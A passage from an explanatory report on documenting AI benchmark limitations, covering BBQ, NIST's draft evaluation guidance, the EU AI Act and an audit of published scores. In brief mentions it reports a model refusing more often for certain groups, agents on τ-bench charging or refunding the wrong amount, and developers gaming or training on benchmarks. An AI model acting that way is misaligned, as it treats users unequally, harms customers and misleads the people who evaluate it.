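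Later researchers found problems beyond the link between BBQ accuracy and reasoning that Desai and colleagues reported. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which introduces a Filipino version, points out that the original study and its non-English successors ran each question only once per model. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that studies calculate the bias score in different ways. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that bias evaluations that discard refusals before scoring cannot detect a model that refuses more often when a question is about certain groups. Its refusal data come from one small model, so they don't show how common such models are.

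### A limitations record for BBQ

The first part of the record covers what BBQ measures and which claims it supports. "Judgement" marks entries that no source states directly.

| Entry | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The English dataset of 58,492 questions from the 2021 paper, without translations or later edits | Parrish and colleagues |
| Review date | 5 December 2026; next review by December 2027, or sooner if new validity evidence appears | Judgement |
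| Construct | Reliance on harmful social stereotypes when answering questions, both when the text lacks the answer and when it contains it | Parrish and colleagues |
| Kind of construct | Formative: a model can follow one stereotype and not another, so scores for different groups need not agree | Judgement |
| Intended use | Finding out in which contexts, and against which groups, a model is likely to show bias | Parrish and colleagues |
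| Population | Multiple-choice questions about short, hand-written texts, covering nine kinds of bias and two combinations in a US English-speaking context | Parrish and colleagues |
| Checks on the items | At least four of five crowdworkers had to agree with the answer key on sampled questions from every template | Parrish and colleagues |
| What those checks show | The answer key is sound; they are not evidence that the scores measure bias | Judgement |
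| Claims supported | "On these questions, the model's unsupported answers tended to follow the stereotypes tested", given a clearly positive bias score on ambiguous texts | Judgement |
| Claims not supported | "The model is unbiased" or "less biased", from a low score; any claim about other cultures or very different kinds of text | Parrish and colleagues |
| | "The model is less biased because its BBQ accuracy is higher" | Judgement, based on Desai and colleagues |
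| | "The model is fair when it screens job applicants or writes stories" | Judgement |

The second part uses the five-entry form. The evidence comes from the named sources, and the other columns are judgements.

| Threat | Evidence | Direction and size | Claims affected | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many questions share a template | The 1,200 questions on religion come from 25 templates (Parrish and colleagues) | No clear direction; a standard error that ignores the templates could be up to seven times too small for religion | Small differences between models or groups | Standard errors clustered by template; more templates |
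| Accuracy depends on reasoning skill | Accuracy follows reasoning scores more closely than other bias scores (Desai and colleagues) | More capable models look less biased; size unknown | Any claim about bias that rests on accuracy | Separate results for ambiguous texts, with the bias score |
| A short text gives away the answer | "Unknown" is correct for every ambiguous text, and the dataset is public (Parrish and colleagues) | A model trained on the data could look too accurate and too unbiased; size unknown | "Newer models are less biased" | Short texts that do contain the answer |
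| Results vary between runs | Earlier studies ran each question once (*Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ*) | No clear direction; size depends on the model | Small differences between models | Repeated runs; the Filipino study used 50 |
| Researchers use different formulas | Bias scores from different studies are not directly comparable (*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*) | Unknown | Comparisons between papers | Publishing the formula and every answer |
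| Scoring may discard refusals | The original study excluded outputs that matched no option, though there were only three (Parrish and colleagues) | Unknown; could hide unequal treatment if a current model refuses often | "The model treats groups alike" | Refusal rates for each group |

The third threat deserves more attention. Parrish and colleagues realised that people might notice the pattern, so they mixed 72 decoys into their human checks, half of them short texts for which "unknown" was wrong. They left the decoys out of the benchmark, reasoning that the models they tested had never seen the data, but that assumption isn't safe for a model trained today.

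### Threats nobody has looked for

A record of limitations can include only the problems that someone has thought of. Parrish and colleagues were unusually frank about BBQ's limits, and warned that accuracy alone misses patterns in a model's wrong answers. But other researchers found BBQ's close relationship with reasoning only later, when they compared it with many other benchmarks. A record written in 2021 could have been honest and complete by the standards of the time and still have left out one of the most important limitations.

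What authors disclose also depends on what they check. Thaeprasit and colleagues found that only about 2% of limitations sections in the ACL papers they examined mentioned leaked or contaminated data. That is low for a problem authors can seldom rule out, even though many of those papers did not introduce a benchmark.

A record also can't settle a dispute about which construct to measure. BBQ is meant to measure stereotyping, and a critic who cares more about whether a model gives different groups equally good advice could accept every entry above and still consider the benchmark irrelevant.

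Authors can make it easier to see what hasn't been tested by listing the checks that found no problem, along with who made them and how. If the BBQ record has no entry on the order of the answer options, for example, readers can't tell whether someone tested it and found no effect or nobody tested it.

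## Who asks for this documentation, and is it filled in?

Most of these templates come from researchers, who cannot require anyone to use them. Several governments, which can, have started to publish guidance on evaluating AI models, but most of it is voluntary and some is still in draft.

### What NIST asks for

In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). The draft is for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or independently test AI. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary.

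The practices come in three groups, which Princeton University's comment on the draft discusses in order:

- *Objectives and benchmarks.* Evaluators define what the evaluation is for, then select benchmarks that suit it.
- *Running the test.* They design a protocol with four things in mind: comparability between models, resemblance to real use, cost, and how far to go to get a model's best performance. They also track the results and look for bugs.
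- *Analysis and reporting.* They estimate the uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims.

The reporting practices overlap most with a limitations record. NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results as well as totals. It also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format or test conditions, which can change the score. NIST covers the statistics in a separate report, AI 800-3.

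NIST took comments until 31 March and did not plan to publish them, so the only public ones are those that commenters posted themselves.

The Princeton University group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement. The draft makes the number of runs per item an optional setting, which evaluators choose by weighing cost against uncertainty. The group also wants evaluators to publish transcripts (full records of what an agent did), which the draft lists only as an emerging practice. On τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, transcripts showed that the agents' most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which a success rate would not have revealed. The group thinks claims should also specify whether a person will check the AI's work, because 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for a system that acts alone.

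NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) makes more fundamental criticisms. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which signed it with 17 other civil rights and civil society groups, had tested language models for racial bias when they recommend houses to buyers. It concluded that the highest-stakes decision is what to measure, since a well-run evaluation can still miss a harm that nobody chose to test for. The groups ask NIST to add tests for disparate treatment (different outputs for identical requests that vary with the person's race or another protected characteristic) and disparate impact (worse outcomes for one group). They also want evaluators to document whether a benchmark can detect such differences. That would take fairly little work, and it would be useful to document the same thing for constructs other than discrimination.

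The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that people increasingly use evaluation results for certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and that many of these people are not technical.

NIST does not appear to have released a final version, but it has issued other drafts since then. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. In November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft, numbered SP 2400-801 in a new style, on evaluating how much AI improves people's ability to do a task (uplift). NIST is accepting comments on that draft until 22 February 2027.

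### International guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science consists of nine countries and the European Union. It completed its first best-practice guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's AI safety institute hosts the document, which builds on the NIST draft and is for third-party evaluators (organisations that test models they did not develop).

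The network asks evaluators to decide why they are evaluating, define the construct, and consider whether the benchmark measures it. It closely follows Bean and colleagues' recommendations on details such as justifying the tasks and metrics, and even borrows their word "phenomenon", so academic work on construct validity has evidently influenced official guidance.

For each benchmark they consider, evaluators should also document whether it measures the construct directly, measures something related, or predicts an outcome of interest. They should inspect the benchmark's items where possible. The network warns that deciding to automate scoring can push evaluators toward constructs that a machine can easily score, so they should make that decision explicitly and check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

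However, the network's guidance excludes building evaluations and interpreting results, and it has no counterpart to NIST's section on analysis and reporting. An evaluator who follows it will have a written definition of the construct but little help deciding which claims the score supports.

The network's scope also excludes refusal tests and "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Many safety benchmarks, probably including BBQ, are of this kind. The network leaves most problems specific to testing agents to other documents.

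### What European law adds

The EU AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to document their evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. They must give this documentation to regulators on request but do not have to publish it, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it exists or is adequate.

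Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. As the International Network notes, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate three properties. *Internal validity* means, roughly, that a result is not due to a flaw in the test, such as leaked answers. *External validity* means that the result also holds in real conditions. *Reproducibility* means that others can obtain the same result.

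Construct validity is not on that list by name. A benchmark that scores honesty by counting a model's apologies could be perfectly reproducible, but a regulator could still object that the count does not carry over to honesty in real use. Whether that objection would succeed depends largely on how strictly the EU interprets "external validity".

According to *The Benchmark Trap*, the Act also requires high-risk systems to be benchmarked for "accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", and the outcome determines whether they may go on the market. If so, a poorly documented benchmark could keep a good product off the market or let a bad one on.

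### An audit of public results

Reuel and colleagues used the software behind their Evaluation Cards to measure how much information accompanies published scores. They applied it to results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The paper's abstract reports 101,843 results and 10 interviews, while the main text reports 101,955 results and 12 interviews. The two result counts differ by only about 0.1%, which hardly affects the findings.

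| Question | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone repeat the test? | Combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric that lack at least one basic setting | 96.5% of 50,461 |
| Is the benchmark documented? | The share of 28 fields that have an entry | Median of 10.7% across 635 benchmarks |
| Has anyone else reported a result? | Pairs of a model and a benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% of 49,865 |

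For the first measure, most results needed only two settings, the temperature (which controls how random the model's answers are) and the maximum answer length. Both can change a score. Tests of agents needed three more fields, including one for the software that runs the agent.

A result fails this measure if any field is empty. Few more results would have passed under a more lenient rule, because the temperature alone was missing from 93.9% of the combinations and the length limit from 95.6%. The measure is already lenient in that it does not require the random seed or the hardware.

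The median benchmark has three of the 28 documentation fields filled in, or 10.7%. This probably understates how much benchmark developers have written, because most of the descriptive fields come from automatically generated benchmark cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. The median benchmark almost certainly has no card, so those fields would be empty even if its developers had discussed its limitations for several pages in a paper.

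Two of the 28 fields were also empty for every benchmark. One is for a link to a plan registered before the evaluation, and the other for whether the benchmark is still maintained. Reuel and colleagues left the maintenance field for developers to fill in voluntarily, so the software could not have completed it.

The single party behind the 98.2% figure is often an independent evaluator or a leaderboard rather than the model's developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The collection covers 5,816 models, many of which few people would presumably bother to test twice.

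More worryingly, where several organisations reported scores on the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). Across all pairs with more than one party, the figure was only 7.2%, so anyone who quotes the 51.9% should state its denominator. Because the temperature and length limit are missing, readers usually can't tell whether a gap is due to chance or to different settings.

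### What the software can overlook

Reuel and colleagues say these gaps are properties of the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That is true, but the public record also includes information that their sources lack. For example, if a developer gave the temperature in a footnote to a model report and nobody copied it into the shared data, the audit would count it as missing.

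This may also affect the comparison between developers and independent evaluators. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs that both groups reported, developers' records contained an average of 0.0% of the basic settings, while independent evaluators' records contained 16.6%. Developers may well disclose less, but independent evaluators may also be more likely to use standard testing software, whose logs the system can read automatically.

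Two of the fields for agents, the evaluation plan and its limits, were empty in every case. If nobody has completed a field, the original formats may not include it.

Matching names is another source of error. The same model can appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", and the software has to match the names that refer to the same model. If it misses a match, two organisations' results look like results for two different models, which raises the share of results reported by only one party. If it wrongly combines two versions of a model, it can show a disagreement that does not exist.

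The audit is good evidence that these public collections rarely contain what a reader needs to interpret a score, but weaker evidence about what developers know or have documented elsewhere.

### Cards and records made by software

The audit depends on two attempts to save people from filling in forms. Auto-BenchmarkCards writes the benchmark cards using information from a catalogue of evaluation specifications, Hugging Face pages and publications. A language model turns this information into a card, which the system then checks for factual consistency. Reuel and colleagues use the resulting text unchanged, so any remaining errors carry over into their own cards.

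The best evidence of how often such cards are wrong comes from BenchmarkCards, an earlier version of the idea. Sokol and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, draft 100 cards from published papers, then asked the benchmarks' authors to check them. Of the 25 who responded, 10 said that everything was correct or needed only minor clarification. Sokol and colleagues say that the authors "largely confirmed" the cards' accuracy, which is generous because up to 15 may have wanted larger changes. The corrections covered dataset sizes, method descriptions, and whether people or a model had labelled the data. Some authors thought that the risks listed on their card did not apply.

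A current model with a separate checking step should do better, but even a perfect summary can contain only what the developer published. If a paper never defines "reasoning", the entry should be blank. A language model might instead write a plausible definition, which would hide the gap from the reader.

Every Eval Ever does something similar for test results, with a shared format, a public collection of evaluation runs, and software that converts results from common testing tools. It can store totals and responses to individual items, so researchers could use it for the correlations and item checks described earlier. It also records whether the evaluator developed the model, worked with the developer or was independent. Evaluators report this themselves, so readers have to trust them.

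These tools are most useful for recording facts a computer already has, such as the sampling temperature, the date and the exact model version. They are much less useful for explaining why a set of items should measure the construct, because somebody has to think of the explanation first.

### Do the cards help readers?

Sokol and colleagues also interviewed 10 people who had evaluated AI models: six PhD students, two postdoctoral researchers, a designer and a technical-sales engineer. Each remote interview took 30 to 45 minutes. Participants first described how they chose benchmarks and what they found difficult, then read an example card and discussed whether it would have helped.

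A strong majority said that cards like this would help them choose and understand benchmarks. They liked the short entries and consistent layout. More than half independently asked for example items and for direct comparisons between similar benchmarks, which the card listed but did not compare.

The study shows that a small group of mostly academic users liked the format. It did not compare people who had a card with people who had only the paper, and participants did not have to choose a benchmark or interpret a score. They also gave their opinions to the card's designers, which tends to make answers more favourable.

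One participant said they would read the overview and the description of the data, and this "would be enough for me to decide". Someone who reads a card that way will not reach the entry on interpretation, and may skip the limitations too. A few others looked for evidence of quality, and one of them said they would go straight to the validation entry to see how people had labelled the data.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed technical evaluators, engineers and policy specialists from nine organisations between February and April 2026. The feedback was generally positive, and one policy specialist called the time saved "huge". Saving time is useful, especially for someone who would otherwise search model reports and leaderboards. But the researchers also used these interviews to design the system, and they leave a systematic usability study to later work. Nobody in either project tested whether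 having a card makes readers less likely to believe a claim that the score does not support.

### When users find that a benchmark is wrong

τ-bench is a recent case of users correcting a benchmark. Princeton University's researchers were using it to study whether agents can tell when they are likely to fail, and found errors in the grading.

Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have wrong answer keys. An agent reports 90% confidence on every task. It correctly completes 81 of the 90 sound tasks (90%) and nine of the ten with wrong keys, so its true success rate is also 90%. The benchmark marks all ten tasks with wrong keys as failures, which lowers the recorded success rate to 81%. The agent therefore looks overconfident by nine percentage points, although it was perfectly calibrated.

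The researchers repeated their analysis on a verified subset without the known grading errors, and almost every agent's predictability score improved. They concluded that such errors can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy, and asked NIST to warn evaluators about this.

Users made the correction in their own analysis, and it does not change the scores that others had already published with the original tasks. A reader who finds one of those scores needs some record of the correction. The maintenance field on Evaluation Cards could at least show when a newer version has replaced a benchmark, but it was empty for all 635.

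A benchmark can also stop working when its scoring tool disappears. RealToxicityPrompts depends on Perspective API, a classifier that is due to shut down, according to *The Benchmark Trap*. Scores from a replacement would not be comparable with the old ones unless someone tested both classifiers on the same text. NFHA warns about the same problem with AI judges and recommends that evaluators document a plan for replacing them. A benchmark card should therefore include the scoring tool's exact version and the date of the last check.

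### Cost, box-ticking and incentives

One objection to this documentation is that it takes too much work. Reuel and colleagues, who agree that forms and checklists duplicate work between teams, rely on automatic collection instead.

That is a good answer for settings and dates, but it doesn't help much with validity evidence, where most of the expense is in running the studies. Reporting the temperature takes one line, yet it is missing from nearly all the results in the audit. Habit and weak incentives are therefore probably more important than cost, at least for the simplest fields.

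People may also fill in the documentation only because it is required. Evaluation Cards show readers which fields are empty, but someone still has to read the entries to catch the vague ones. Official guidance could help by requiring evaluators to justify their choices as well as list them. The International Network already requires this for tasks and metrics.

Sokol and colleagues warn that detailed accounts of a benchmark's limitations could help people game it. They propose alerting benchmark owners when someone changes a card, and having someone verify the changes. These checks would protect cards from tampering, but they would not stop anyone from exploiting an accurately described limitation. Fixing the benchmark is usually a better response, since a developer who wants to game it can look for the weakness without help. The case for sharing some details only with an independent body,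 as STREAM allows, is stronger for dangerous capabilities.

The incentive problem is harder. A company gains from a high score and may lose from explaining why the score means less than it seems to. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) shows that developers also have reasons to care about quality, because they use safety evaluations to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. The company acknowledges that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". But a developer can learn about an evaluation's flaws without publishing them. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh et al., 2026) points out that private methods, code and data make it harder for others to scrutinise an evaluation or build on it.

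FrontierMath shows why disclosure matters. *The Benchmark Trap* recounts how OpenAI funded this mathematics benchmark, which the research group Epoch AI created, and how both kept the partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. They had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Readers needed to know about the relationship to judge o3's score, although none of this shows that o3 was bad at mathematics or that OpenAI broke the agreement. A voluntary card would not have revealed the relationship while both organisations wanted to keep it secret.

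Independent testing and legal requirements are better remedies for deliberate secrecy than another template. A template still gives a regulator or buyer specific questions to ask, such as who paid for the benchmark and who could see the items.

### Is the real problem who has power over evaluation?

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft argue that benchmarks have problems beyond technical flaws. High scores bring companies prestige, citations and public trust. As competitive AI systems become more expensive to develop, more of these rewards go to a few well-funded laboratories. Popular benchmarks also become standards that everyone else has to meet, so they influence which systems people build.

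Branford and Kraft draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who used the term *structural injustice* for harm that results from many people following normal practices, each of which may be defensible. A small laboratory that reports its score on a famous benchmark does nothing wrong, but it adds to that benchmark's authority. If the benchmark neglects the laboratory's language or region, the laboratory may be helping to maintain a standard that disadvantages it.

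They cite a study that Kraft co-wrote on 20 question-answering benchmarks. It found that several contained too many questions about men or Western places, and that elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones. They also describe the low and unstable pay of many people who write and label test items. Better documentation could record these facts without changing them.

They add that growing awareness of benchmarks' flaws has not made benchmarks less important, and take this as a sign that measurement quality cannot explain benchmarks' authority. That is probably right, since people also use benchmarks because they are convenient and everyone else uses them. But benchmarks' continued importance is not good evidence that documentation cannot help, because the audit suggests that people have barely tried it, at least in a form that readers can easily find.

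A benchmark can be useful for a narrow claim and also give its creators too much influence. ImageNet is one of the most visible benchmarks ever, and its scores helped to predict how well models would classify other images. Branford and Kraft go too far when they say that many highly visible benchmarks do nothing except mislead the public and exclude people from the debate.

Documentation also helps their cause. Kraft and her co-authors could study who made 20 benchmarks and whom the questions were about only because they could find that information. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked evaluators to record whether a benchmark can detect discrimination. That record would let outsiders challenge the choice of benchmark before anyone relies on the score.

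The people who design a card's template decide which questions it includes, and those who fill it in decide what to write. Reuel and colleagues plan to let outside contributors propose changes to their cards and decide on them by consensus. This would give more people a say in what evaluators report about a benchmark, but not in which benchmarks companies use or what regulators accept as evidence.
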